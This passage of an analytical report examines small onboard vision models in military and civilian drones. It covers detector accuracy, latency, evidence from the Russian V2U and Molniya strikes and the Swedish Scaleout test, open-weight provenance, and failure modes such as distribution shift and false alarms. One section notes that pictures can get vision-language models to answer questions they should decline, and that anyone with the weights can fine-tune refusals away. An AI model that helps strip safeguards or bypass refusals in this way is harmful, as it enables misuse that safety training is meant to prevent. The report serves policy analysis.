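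F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Detector | Parameters | Objects found | False boxes | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWLv2 | 428 million | 21,408 | 47,058 | 27.6% |
| LLMDet | 435 million | 6,308 | 8,009 | 12.5% |
| Grounding DINO, best setting | 218 million | 3,409 | 2,233 | 7.4% |
| YOLOE | 26 million | 1,767 | 3,045 | 3.9% |
| YOLO-World | 60 million | 1,269 | 1,744 | 2.8% |

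The two detectors small enough to run comfortably on a drone found at most about 2 percent of the objects. OWLv2 found a quarter of them, but more than two-thirds of its boxes were false.

Tsourveloudis concludes that confusion between similar names, such as "vehicle", "small car" and "passenger car", is the main cause of the detectors' errors. When Grounding DINO received all 80 names at once, it found only 218 objects. It found 3,409 when given only the names of categories in the picture, one at a time. That is still less than 4 percent of the objects, so confusing names cannot explain most of the misses. These detectors learned mainly from pictures taken at ground level, where a car's wheels are visible, and many objects in the aerial pictures are tiny. Adding "aerial view of" to each name didn't help Grounding DINO. It returned fewer false boxes but also found fewer objects.

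The test was hard, and accuracy should be higher on images from a drone flying low over large, distinct objects. LLMDet's F1 score was 53 percent on one of the test's four image collections, which has clearer and less crowded pictures. Fixed score thresholds may also have removed some correct boxes. The feedlot detector's 84.3 percent mAP50 is a different measure on an easier task, but it suggests why someone who knows in advance what to look for would still train a detector.

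### How a small vision-language model produces an answer

A vision-language model joins a vision encoder to a language model. *Cloud, Edge, or Split?* (Azimi, Farahani and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps in SmolVLM-256M, a 256-million-parameter model from Hugging Face. Azimi and colleagues used it to answer questions about power lines and bridges, such as whether any component was damaged.

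The software first resizes the picture so that its longer side is 2,048 pixels, then cuts it into tiles of 512 by 512. A photograph with sides in the ratio 4:3 gives 12 tiles, and the software adds a small copy of the whole picture as a thirteenth. The vision encoder divides each tile into 1,024 patches and describes each patch with 768 numbers. Next, a step called projection merges each block of 16 neighbouring patches into one token, which leaves 64 tokens per tile:

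Image tokens = 64 × 13 = 832

The language model takes in these 832 tokens together with the question, then writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Because it has learned from a large amount of text, it can connect the picture with general knowledge, for instance that brown stains on a metal tower may be rust.

On a Jetson computer, the whole process took 2.76 seconds per question on average and used about 26 joules of energy and up to 854 MB of graphics memory. Turning the picture into tokens took about half the time. The researchers didn't measure whether the answers were correct.

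*Seeing at the Edge* (Liao, Kondle et al., 2026) measured the speed and accuracy of Qwen2-VL-2B, a 2024 model from Alibaba with about 2.2 billion parameters. On a Jetson Orin Nano Super, the model took 5.58 seconds per answer and got 16 of 25 questions right. Processing the image and question took 0.74 seconds, and writing an answer of about 120 tokens took most of the rest. A one-word answer would therefore take less than a second. But when the researchers cut off answers at 32 tokens, the model got only 8 right, probably because many answers stopped before reaching the point. On a Raspberry Pi 5 without an accelerator, a full answer took almost 23 seconds.

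Running the model on a server is much faster than running it on the drone if the connection is good. Azimi and colleagues ran SmolVLM-256M on a server and simulated mobile connections of different quality. With a good connection, the answer came back in about 0.8 seconds, including the time to send the picture. With a poor one, it took 3.87 seconds, longer than running the model on the drone. Speed therefore gives a user a reason to choose a hosted model, where the provider's controls apply, unless jamming or rough terrain disrupts the connection.

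### Current small models

The models in the table range from 3.9 million parameters to several billion. Jetson AI Lab's *Qwen3.5 0.8B* page offers Alibaba's smallest current vision-language model in a form ready to run on Jetson computers. *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science* (2026) lists 4.5 billion "effective" parameters for the E4B version of Gemma 4, which Google DeepMind released in April 2026. Liquid AI has since updated the series of models for phones and embedded devices that it introduced in *LFM2-VL*. The fastest speed in the table comes from *Core Upgrades Enable Structured Outputs on Edge*, an unsigned web summary of that update, so it is less reliable than the researchers' measurements.

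| Model | Developer | Parameters | Licence | Memory | Speed on an embedded computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOE-26n (detector) | Ultralytics | 3.9 million | AGPL-3.0 | 8 MB for weights | – |
| YOLOE-26s (detector) | Ultralytics | 10.7 million | AGPL-3.0 | 21 MB for weights | – |
| SmolVLM-256M | Hugging Face | 256 million | Apache 2.0 | 854 MB at peak | 2.76 s per answer (Jetson) |
| LFM2.5-VL-450M | Liquid AI | 450 million | Liquid AI's own | 0.9 GB for weights | 0.24 s per image (Jetson Orin) |
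| Qwen3.5 0.8B | Alibaba | 0.8 billion | Apache 2.0 | 1.6 GB for weights | – |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Google DeepMind | 4.5 billion effective | Apache 2.0 | Under 12 GB in use | – |

The figures for weights assume 2 bytes per parameter. At that 16-bit precision, YOLO26s took 7.2 milliseconds per image on an Orin Nano Super. An exported YOLOE-26s should run at close to the same speed because it does about the same amount of arithmetic.

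Running a vision-language model takes much more memory than its weights alone. *Fine-Grained Generative Hallucination Detection and Correction for Aerial Image Captioning* (2026), which is also the source of the Gemma figure, reports that a model with 1 billion parameters uses about 5 GB, although its weights should take up only 2 GB. That would fit on an 8 GB Orin Nano but leave little room for anything else. The 16 GB Orin NX weighs about 180 grams with its carrier board and draws 25 watts, according to *Onboard Lightweight LLM Reasoning for Human-Aware Safe UAV Navigation* (2026).

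GovAI's *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* forecasts that it will take at least one to three years for models as capable as today's frontier models to fit on most drones.

### How far a drone flies while the model works

A drone keeps moving while its computer processes a picture:

Distance = speed × delay

At 20 metres per second, a drone travels 20 × 0.03 = 0.6 metres in 30 milliseconds, about the delay of a small fixed-class detector. In 2 seconds it travels 20 × 2 = 40 metres. The measured delays give these distances:

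| Model | Computer | Delay | Distance at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10n, fixed classes | Jetson Orin Nano | 31 ms | 0.6 m |
| Ref-YOLO-World, text prompt | iPhone 15 Pro | 64 ms | 1.3 m |
| LFM2.5-VL-450M | Jetson Orin | 242 ms | 4.8 m |
| SmolVLM-256M | Jetson | 2.76 s | 55 m |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | Jetson Orin Nano Super | 5.58 s | 112 m |

The picture hardly changes while the drone flies 0.6 metres, so the autopilot can steer by the detector's boxes. After 55 metres, the tent may be behind the drone. A model that slow can't guide the flight from moment to moment, but it can answer a question that stays relevant for a while, such as whether a tent looks abandoned. The drone can also hover while it waits for the answer.

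Developers can combine fast and slow models. In the drone navigation system described in *Onboard Lightweight LLM Reasoning for Human-Aware Safe UAV Navigation*, a vision network checked the surroundings about ten times a second. A small language model assessed each new category of object once, and the software stored the result for reuse. The drone therefore had to wait for the language model only when it encountered a new category.

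### What text prompts save and what they cost

Text prompts save the work of collecting and labelling pictures. They help most when nobody knows in advance what the drone will have to find, or when the list changes between flights. They can also help in building a fixed-class detector. Ultralytics suggests using YOLOE to draw the first set of boxes, having people correct them, and training a faster model on the result. All of this can happen on the user's own computer, so even the labelling may not require a hosted model.

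Accepting text prompts mainly reduces accuracy in an open-vocabulary detector and mainly adds time and energy use in a vision-language model. *A Review of Vision-Based Vehicle Detection for UAV-Based Traffic Monitoring* (2026) reports that a vehicle detector used about 0.23 joules per image on an Orin NX. SmolVLM-256M used more than 100 times as much energy for one question. The difference matters little if a drone queries the model every few minutes, but running the model continuously would drain the battery sooner.

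### Whether these models can refuse

A detector returns only boxes and scores, so it cannot decline a request or explain why. A developer could block certain words in the text encoder, but that would cover only one of the three ways to set what YOLOE detects.

A vision-language model answers in text, and developers can train it to refuse much as they would a chatbot. In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned open models of about 7 billion parameters on pictures paired with safe answers, and the models then refused many more harmful requests. *MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) tests refusals by pairing pictures with questions about subjects such as fraud and physical harm. It found that a relevant picture could get a model to answer a question it should have declined. Both studies are older than the models in the table, and the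 models they tested were mostly much larger than SmolVLM-256M.

Neither study tests whether a model will decline to find or describe objects in aerial pictures, and it is hard to say whether it should. An insurer might reasonably ask "Which of these vehicles is damaged?" after a flood, and a soldier could ask the same question about a similar picture. A hosted model's provider can check the account's other activity, but a model on a drone has only the picture and the question. Anyone who holds the weights can also fine-tune the model to remove its refusals.

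## What has been found in drones used or tested since 2025

Analysts have linked one Russian attack drone to YOLOv5, and a Swedish company has named the smallest YOLOv8 model as the detector in a drone that pursued targets without an operator. For most other drones, the public evidence is a computer found in wreckage, a video, or a statement from a ministry or manufacturer. Such evidence can show that a drone could run a vision model, but it rarely shows which model the drone ran or what the model did.

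### Russia's V2U

The V2U is a Russian drone with a range of about 40 to 60 kilometres. One version carries a warhead, and another carries extra batteries and a parachute so that Russian forces can reuse it for reconnaissance. Ukrainian specialists have taken apart V2Us that came down in Ukraine, and CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* relays their findings. CSIS relied on public reports, Russian Telegram channels and interviews, including with Ukrainian soldiers, and did not examine the drones itself.

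The specialists found an Nvidia Jetson Orin module on a Chinese circuit board. V2Us from June and July 2025 also had LTE modems, which connect to mobile phone networks, so an operator could have sent them commands in flight. Those from October and November had no modem or other radio link.

Without a link, nobody can steer the drone or approve an attack after launch. But the software may not be choosing the target, because the drone could be flying to coordinates that somebody entered beforehand. The Jetson module isn't proof of automated targeting either, since the drone may carry it only for navigation. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that the V2U's computer compares live camera images with stored images of the ground to navigate when jamming blocks GPS.

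The evidence about the software is better. CSIS writes that the V2U "reportedly" uses a trained YOLOv5 network to search for and select targets. CSIS also mentions an analysis of recovered software that pointed to a planned cargo version, so someone had evidently read at least part of the software. But CSIS says the network recognises vehicles, infrastructure and human activity by contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification", which is not entirely consistent with YOLOv5, since YOLOv5 assigns classes. The drone may run two programs, or the description may be imprecise.

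CSIS also cites a May 2025 incident in which seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. CSIS treats this as autonomous target selection by a group of drones. However, V2Us recovered in the following two months still had modems, so an operator may have redirected the seven drones, and an observer on the ground couldn't have told whether that had happened.

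The evidence that the drones cooperate is weaker still. V2Us have distinctive wing markings, and CSIS suggests that the drones may use their cameras to identify each other by these markings, but says it cannot confirm this.

CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous drone. That seems fair for the autumn 2025 versions of the V2U, but it may not apply to every V2U. DroneXL, citing the New York Times, reports that on some flights the software only steered the drone to a target that a person had picked. One V2U could therefore have used autonomous target selection while another with the same computer used only terminal guidance.

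### The basic Molniya

The Molniya is an attack drone made of foam and plywood. Russian volunteers designed it in garage workshops, and the first reports of its use in combat date from May 2024. The state later paid for mass production. According to CSIS, the first version cost about $300, while the Lancet, a more sophisticated Russian attack drone, costs around $50,000. In September 2025, Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and 400 Lancets.

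All mass-produced Molniyas have a simple form of terminal guidance. After the operator marks a target, the software follows a moving object that contrasts with its background. CSIS says the software doesn't classify what it follows, so it could follow a cow as well as a truck.

Software can follow a patch of contrast without a neural network, and CSIS doesn't say whether the Molniya uses one. If the drone doesn't, there are no weights for a developer to license or withhold. The debate about open models may therefore not apply to the most widely used function in these cases.

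### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

Ukrainian officials say that in May 2026 Russia began testing Molniyas over Zaporizhzhia that worked differently from earlier ones, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation. The city is about 14 kilometres from the front. On 3 July, the radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, reported that a Molniya carrying a camera and a computer, but no antenna for receiving commands, had struck a Ukrainian facility. He wrote that Russia was using the V2U "to train its neural network", which suggests that the V2U and the Molniya share software.

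On 6 July, a group of about six drones reached Zaporizhzhia without transmitting any radio signals. Operators had programmed one of them to fly to a particular gas station. The New York Times report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) says that the drone chose its exact target, most likely propane tanks, once it was close. According to DroneXL, it failed to get around an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering there. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

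On this account, the three died because the drone failed to avoid a building, and not because the software mistook them for a target.

Ukrainian forensic investigators, military officers and drone specialists examined wreckage from this strike and others in the city. Their case for autonomy rests on four findings:

| Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The drones had no antennas and sent no signals | No pilot steered them by radio | They could have flown to preset coordinates |
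| They carried Jetson Orin modules | They could run a detector | The modules could have served only for navigation |
| The memory held pictures of terrain | The drones navigated by camera | Whether the software also chose targets |
| The code listed kinds of objects to recognise and attack | The software could pick out a target | Whether it did so on this flight |

Only the code bears directly on the choice of target. Investigators could read it because the module wasn't encrypted. DroneXL's description of the code as "proof of what the hardware was doing" is too strong, because the code shows only what the software was built to do, and the public knows of it only through Ukrainian officials, who represent one side in the war. The drone crashed on the way to its target, so the crash site doesn't show what it was aiming at.

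DroneXL also argues that a drone flying to preset coordinates would have no use for a Jetson module. But DroneXL itself reports that the V2U uses the same kind of module to navigate by camera, which suggests that such a drone could use one too.

Outsiders have confirmed only the hardware. Ukrainian officials showed reporters debris from two other drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules inside were Jetson Orins. Meduza notes that the New York Times article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. DroneXL says that wreckage from that strike contained a module, but The Insider mentions only modules from other drones. If investigators read the code on another drone's module, the conclusion about the drone in the strike assumes that both ran the same software, which is likely for drones of the same type in the same series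 of attacks.

Even if the Ukrainian account is entirely correct, people picked the gas station, and the software was supposed to pick an object there. Someone could argue that the station was the target and the tank only the aim point, which would make this closer to terminal guidance. That argument is weaker if the software would have attacked any tank it found along the way, which is unclear from the published accounts. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone specialist at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the drone to Kramer as "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects".

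Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Kramer that these would be the first documented civilian deaths caused by a Russian drone with a self-targeting system. Ruberry reports that experts believe they are the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop. Both statements cover only Russia, and they may conflict with a CSIS study, which says that Russia kept developing the V2U "despite resulting civilian casualties", though those casualties may have been injuries.

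It is unclear how many of these drones Russia has used. *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі* (Костенко, 2026), a Ukrainian news report from three days before the strike, quotes Beskrestnov as saying that Russia was using autonomous Molniyas in Zaporizhzhia on a mass scale, but Kramer calls the system experimental. The city's acting mayor counted 54 drone strikes on gas stations in the 24 days to 27 July, but that count doesn't separate autonomous drones from piloted ones. Serhiy Minaiev, the colonel in charge of the city's air defences, believes Russia is looking for the system's mistakes to fix them, which would fit a test programme, even a large one.

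### Other wreckage and the Lancet footage

Ukrainian investigators have also found Jetson modules in a version of the Shahed long-range attack drone and in the S-71M cruise missile. According to The Insider, markings on the missile's module show it was made in March 2025, when Western export restrictions on Russia were already in force.

These finds provide little evidence about software. In the Shahed, the module is part of a new signal-processing unit. UNITED24 Media reports that this unit "is believed to enable" target recognition and terminal guidance, so investigators inferred its purpose from the hardware.

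The Russian manufacturer Kronshtadt has promoted its large Orion drone as increasingly autonomous. But Ukrainian specialists who examined downed Orions found none of the advanced computing hardware that onboard AI usually needs, and CSIS concludes that people pilot the drone in the conventional way.

Video is harder to interpret than wreckage. ZALA Aero, which makes the Lancet, says the drone has hit fast-moving targets, including Ukrainian sea drones. The company's description suggests that AI plays a decisive part in the final approach. Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of one such strike told CSIS that the flight path looked more like that of a drone under direct human control. They thought an onboard algorithm would have had difficulty producing those manoeuvres.

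The specialists' doubts concern only the sea drone case. A Lancet operator said in an interview that operators can switch on a feature called "Ira" in the final approach, and that it then "takes over and does the job". The operator still chooses when to use it, so this too is terminal guidance. This account may be accurate for other attacks even if the specialists are right about the sea drone.

CSIS traced the name to IRRA, software that ZALA sells with its civilian drones for inspecting energy infrastructure and finding fires and floods. CSIS concludes that the military and civilian drones run the same software. The similar names make this plausible, but CSIS doesn't cite an examination of the code. If CSIS is right, the Lancet is another example of civilian vision software in a weapon, but its manufacturer already owned the software and didn't need permission to reuse it.

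### Ukraine's systems

Ukrainian forces use more than 70 different systems with AI and computer vision to strike targets, according to *Smart weapons*, an undated statement by the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine. More than 200 Ukrainian companies make AI-enabled drones, and the ministry wants every drone on the front line to have computer vision and AI.

The ministry's count of 70 AI systems is of limited use because the ministry applies the term broadly, to navigation by camera, recognition of equipment and people, and terminal guidance. The government's online marketplace for military technology lists 46 AI products, including image stabilisation as well as target recognition. The ministry doesn't say how many of the 70 systems do each job or how many drones carry them.

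The ministry says that a human operator makes the final decision on selecting and attacking a target. This probably describes ordinary practice accurately, since it matches how terminal guidance works and how the firms in the earlier CSIS study of Ukraine described their products.

Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, told the New York Times that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system. Meduza places such tests in Russian-annexed Crimea and says nobody has reported any deaths from them. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes an unconfirmed report, made public in June 2026, that Ukrainian drones in a "Terminator mode" killed Russian soldiers near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, without human oversight. If the report is true, software in Ukrainian drones was selecting people to kill two years before the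 Zaporizhzhia strike.

The ministry gives more detail about training data than about models. It has opened its Avengers Labs platform, which has 5 million labelled battlefield frames, to Ukrainian defence companies. Most of the frames come from DELTA, the military's combat information system. More than 100 companies also have access to a second collection, mainly of aerial targets, that includes thermal images. Many of the 5 million frames probably show the same objects moments apart, but they are still far more than the few hundred images that can be enough for fine-tuning.

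The statement's only accuracy figure is for Avengers Labs, which detects 70 percent of the enemy equipment that appears in DELTA's video streams and takes 2.2 seconds to detect each piece. This figure is recall, and the ministry doesn't give the precision. A delay of 2.2 seconds would be very long for a small detector on a drone, which suggests that the software runs on servers and helps people who are watching the video. The 70 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to how well the drones' own detectors perform.

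### The Scaleout test in Sweden

The clearest account of a small model in a system that chooses targets comes from a demonstration. Researchers from Uppsala University founded Scaleout Systems in 2018 to develop machine learning for civilian trucks, according to 24 Канал's *Шведський стартап розробив малу ШІ-модель для автономного розпізнавання й атаки цілей дронами* (2026). The company turned to defence after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and joined a NATO programme for start-ups in 2025. It now works on ALMA, a cheap attack drone from the Swedish arms maker BAE Systems Bofors. Nordic Defence Sector describes ALMA as a concept that Bofors presented in January 2026, so it is not yet in service.

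The test took place that month on a snow-covered range, though most press reports appeared only in September. According to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом сам обрав ціль* (2026), the drone detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and released an explosive. People had defined the mission and pressed the start button, and a pilot stood by but didn't intervene. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, adds that people drew the map the drone relied on, limiting where it could look.

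This would count as an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, despite the map and the standby pilot, because the software selected the vehicle and a person could only have stopped it.

Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), an engineering post from February, describes a drone test at Karlskoga in −18°C, with fog and little contrast between objects and the snow. The drone ran YOLOv8 Nano, the smallest YOLOv8 model, on a Jetson Orin Nano. The detector processed each image in about 30 milliseconds, and a separate scoring rule ranked the objects it found.

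The February post and the September reports probably concern the same event, since the place, season and company match, but they may describe different drones or different runs. The aircraft is an Airolit S1 in the post but an ALMA in InternetUA's report, and the vehicles listed in the post don't include an armoured engineering vehicle.

The reports also disagree about the radio link. Downing (2026), in *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, writes that the drones need "zero external comms", whereas InternetUA says that the link stayed up throughout. Both could be true if the software never used the link. The demonstration would then show that the drone could find and choose a target with its own computer, but not how it would behave if jamming cut the link.

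Scaleout sells the technology and supplied most of the information about it. Its post omits the detector's precision and recall and the number of failed runs. BAE Systems Bofors didn't mention the hit in its press release about the event, according to InternetUA. One success on a test range shows a small detector can be sufficient, but it doesn't show how often the drone would choose correctly among vehicles it had never seen, or with civilian vehicles nearby. Andreas Hellander, Scaleout's chief executive, says frequent retraining would help. The company believes it can adapt a model trained in a desert to a city within a day.

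Other developers use much larger models. TechSpot reports that in a test in California, the start-up Scout AI used a model with more than 100 billion parameters to plan a mission. That model passed tasks to models of around 10 billion parameters on a ground vehicle and a drone, and the drone destroyed the target. At half a byte per parameter, the smaller models would take up about 5 GB, which could just fit on an Orin Nano with 8 GB of memory. The planning model would need at least 50 GB. It divided a typed command into tasks for several machines, which a detector can't do.

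### Whether the models came from open weights

These cases show that small models are enough for some targeting functions. A detector with a few million parameters can find vehicles of known types quickly enough to steer a drone, and a simple rule can then choose among them. Following an object that a person has marked may require even less. The models' origins are harder to establish.

Part of the difficulty is that a name like "YOLOv5" refers to both a design and a set of published weights. A drone maker could download the weights and fine-tune them, or use only the public code to train the network from random weights. Either method would produce a YOLOv5 model, but only the first starts from published weights.

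| System | Model named in public | What is known about its weights |
|---|---|---|
| V2U | YOLOv5, "reportedly" (CSIS) | Someone trained the network, but its starting point is unknown |
| Basic Molniya | None | The software may not use a neural network |
| Molniya, 2026 test versions | None | Ukrainian officials say they read the code, but the published accounts name no model |
| Lancet | None, only the software package IRRA (CSIS) | Unknown |
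| Ukrainian systems | None in the ministry's statement | Unknown for individual systems, though some firms build on existing models |
| Scaleout's drone | YOLOv8 Nano (Scaleout) | Published weights exist, but the company doesn't say whether it started from them |

The best evidence that these drones use open-weight models is the earlier CSIS study's finding that Ukrainian firms build on open-source vision software and existing models. Starting from a free pretrained detector is also cheaper, so a small firm would need a good reason to train one from scratch. The only two detectors anyone has named are from the YOLO family, and Ultralytics has published pretrained weights for both.

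Some developers have the means to train a model from random weights. A company with access to 5 million labelled frames could train a small detector this way. In Russia, a state aviation institute maintains its own database for training vision networks, and ZALA has years of pictures from civilian work. Kushnikov's remark about virtual reality suggests that the Molniya's developers generated some of their training pictures on a computer, which would make them less dependent on photographs.

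CSIS also reports that Russian developers adapt open-weight models such as Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek for government and military use. This is good evidence that Russia relies on foreign open models in general. But these are large language model families, and CSIS doesn't say that any of these models runs on a V2U or a Molniya.

Many of the detectors in these drones probably began as published weights. The claim that most did is an inference, because nobody has published a count, and even the two named models could have been trained from random weights.

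Investigators with an unencrypted module could test whether its model was fine-tuned from published weights by comparing the two sets of weights. Fine-tuning often leaves many of a network's weights close to their starting values, so a fine-tuned copy of YOLOv5 should resemble the published file far more than a separately trained network would. The published accounts of the Zaporizhzhia strike don't mention such a comparison. The result would matter for policy because withholding the weights wouldn't stop a maker who uses the public code to train a network from random weights.

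## Where small onboard models fail

Benchmark scores mostly come from clear images that contain the objects the detector is trained to find. In use, a drone may fly in fog or at dusk, over places unlike those in its detector's training images, and most of its footage contains no object of interest. Under these conditions, a detector misses more objects, and a larger share of its detections are wrong.

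### Small and distant objects

The further away an object is, the fewer pixels it covers. If a camera has a 90-degree field of view, the scene is twice as wide as it is distant, so:

Pixels across the object = picture width in pixels × object width ÷ (2 × distance)

Suppose a rescue drone is looking for a car 5 metres long, seen from the side, and its software shrinks each picture to 640 pixels across:

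| Distance | Width of the scene | Pixels across the car |
|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 1,000 m | 3 |
| 200 m | 400 m | 8 |
| 100 m | 200 m | 16 |
| 25 m | 50 m | 64 |

At 500 metres, a car covers too few pixels to show clearly. In *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, reports a Ukrainian drone manufacturer's complaint that the cameras on small piloted attack drones cannot recognise targets at that distance. A longer lens puts more pixels on the car but narrows the view, and larger images slow the detector down.

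Late recognition also leaves little time for a person to step in. At 20 metres per second, a drone covers the last 100 metres in five seconds.

### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the pictures a model learned from and those it processes in use. A detector trained on brown cows in green fields may have learned to rely partly on the green background, because that helped during training. It may then miss the same cows on snow, and testing it on more pictures of cows in green fields would not reveal the problem.

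*Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026), a review by Dutch and Swedish defence researchers, reports that changes in weather, surroundings and the look of objects can all cause such failures. Military developers have a particular problem because large, representative collections of military images are expensive or impossible to obtain. Computer-generated images can add variety, but the review finds no assurance that they will match what a detector later encounters, since developers can't anticipate every condition.

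*AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) shows how large the drop can be for search-and-rescue detectors. Vinaykumar and Kamasani trained three detectors of different designs, including YOLO11, to find people in two public collections of aerial pictures. HERIDAL contains high-altitude photographs of wilderness, and SARD contains frames from lower drone video of actors playing lost or injured people. They altered the test pictures to simulate nine conditions at three strengths each, which, with the unaltered pictures, gave 168 combinations of detector, collection and condition. They chose each detector's score threshold beforehand on clear pictures and kept it fixed, as a rescue team would have to.

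The table gives YOLO11's recall with each condition at full strength:

| Condition | HERIDAL | SARD |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 76.9% | 89.1% |
| Sun glare on water | 65.3% | 66.6% |
| Smoke | 40.7% | 39.1% |
| Muddy water | 16.3% | 19.1% |
| Dust | 10.4% | 5.8% |
| Rain | 5.6% | 85.5% |
| Motion blur | 0.3% | 47.8% |
| Low light | 0% | 0% |

Blur did far more damage in HERIDAL than in SARD because the simulation scaled it to the size of the picture. At full strength, it smeared each point across 100 pixels in HERIDAL and 16 in SARD. Most people in both collections were roughly 32 to 96 pixels across, so the HERIDAL smear was longer than most of the people in the images. The same scaling probably explains the rain results.

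In simulated low light, none of the three detectors found anyone in either collection. The simulation kept about 4.5 percent of the light, which the paper compares to dim dusk rather than darkness. Lowering the score threshold would hardly have helped, since average precision, which covers all thresholds, was also close to zero. Even when the simulation kept a third of the light, YOLO11's recall was only 18.4 percent on SARD and 4.7 percent on HERIDAL.

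Because simulated dusk differs from real dusk, Vinaykumar and Kamasani also tested YOLO11 on 300 real night pictures from drones, and it found 2 of the 759 people in them. The pictures showed city scenes, unlike anything in its training, so darkness was probably not the only cause. Further training on darkened pictures raised recall at the darkest simulated setting to 18.8 percent on SARD, but the detector still found only 4 people in the real night pictures. Both authors are at an American high school, and they have published their code and results, so others can repeat the test.

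The pattern is similar in real photographs. *FlyAwareV2* (2025) describes a model that assigns a class to every pixel instead of drawing boxes. After training on computer-generated scenes in clear weather, it averaged an IoU of 48.7 percent across classes on real daytime pictures, 21.3 percent at night and 12.9 percent in fog.

A change of location alone can cause errors. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, trained car detectors on aerial photographs of Selwyn in New Zealand and tested them on photographs of Utah with the same resolution. YOLOv8 scored 62.9 percent on AP50, the equivalent of mAP50 for a single class. The same design scored 75.4 percent when its training included generated images resembling Utah, so the change of location had probably lowered its score by at least 12 points.

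Distribution shift also affects models that use thermal cameras, which work in the dark. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) tested YOLOv8 models that detect flying drones. Models trained on greyscale collections scored below 10 percent on another collection, even though a box needed an IoU of only 0.25 to count as correct. Automatic contrast adjustment could also make a detector suddenly lose a drone it had been following.

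Combatants deliberately create some of the shift between training images and battlefield images. Russian and Ukrainian forces use inflatable and plywood decoys, smokescreens and cloaks that hide body heat, according to Steckler's Carnegie Endowment paper *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026). A detector classifies objects only by appearance, so labeling a plywood tank "tank" is what its developers trained it to do. Developers can add pictures of decoys to the training set, but the other side can then build different decoys.

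### Rare objects and false alarms

Even if a detector performs as well in the air as on its benchmark, most of its detections may be wrong when the object is rare. Suppose a drone's camera records 1,000 scenes, of which 5 contain the object. The detector finds the object in 95 percent of those scenes and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of the others:

True detections = 5 × 0.95 = 4.75

False detections = 995 × 0.01 = 9.95

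Share of detections that are right = 4.75 ÷ (4.75 + 9.95) = 32%

The detector returns about 5 true and 10 false detections, so only about a third are right. The result depends heavily on the base rate, meaning how common the object is. The same detector gives very different results at other base rates:

| Scenes with the object, out of 1,000 | True detections | False detections | Share that are right |
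|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 5 | 99% |
| 50 | 47.5 | 9.5 | 83% |
| 5 | 4.75 | 9.95 | 32% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 9.99 | 9% |

A base rate of 5 in 1,000 is realistic for some searches. Fang and colleagues cut their Utah photographs into squares 14 metres wide, and only 1,510 of the 270,557 squares in the test set contained a car.

Benchmarks usually have a much higher base rate. The 862 SARD test pictures contain 1,097 people. On the clear versions, Vinaykumar and Kamasani's Faster R-CNN detector had a precision of 96.7 percent, with 33 false boxes, or about 0.04 per picture. If a rescue team used it where only 5 pictures in 1,000 contained a person, the same error rates would give about 4 true boxes and 38 false ones, a precision of about 10 percent. Strong glare on water would make this much worse, since it raised the number of false boxes in the test from 33 to 655.

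People can improve these odds by sending the drone where the object is common. Software can also ignore boxes that appear in only one frame, but this won't help with a tractor that resembles the object from every angle. In the 5-in-1,000 example, 95 percent of detections would be right only if the detector raised a false alarm in no more than about one of every 4,000 scenes without the object.

When a person checks the detections, false alarms mostly waste time. The checker looks at 15 pictures instead of 1,000 and rejects 10. Tsourveloudis similarly says that the open-vocabulary detector OWLv2 produces too many false boxes for fully autonomous use but may be acceptable if people filter the results.

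In this example, a drone that attacks its first detection without anyone checking it will attack the wrong thing about two times in three. Some of the false detections will be rocks or shadows, but the things that look most like a military truck are other trucks, which may have civilians in them. The numbers are illustrative. Outsiders can't repeat the calculation for the Ukrainian ministry's systems or Scaleout's drone without knowing their false-alarm rates.

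Failing to detect people is also dangerous. Vinaykumar and Kamasani found that when detectors failed, they usually returned no box rather than a misplaced one. The output for a picture of missed people was therefore the same as for a picture with no people in it. If a weapon's software checked for bystanders before an attack, a failure of this kind at dusk would wrongly indicate that none were present.

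### Recognising an object and judging whether an attack is lawful

A correct detection doesn't settle whether an attack would be lawful. The law of war protects civilians, as well as soldiers who have surrendered or whose wounds have put them out of the fight. It also forbids an attack on a military target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, a rule called proportionality. The same box and label can fit very different situations:

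| Detector's output | What is happening | What the output leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Person, 0.91 | A soldier has put down a rifle and raised both hands | The soldier is surrendering |
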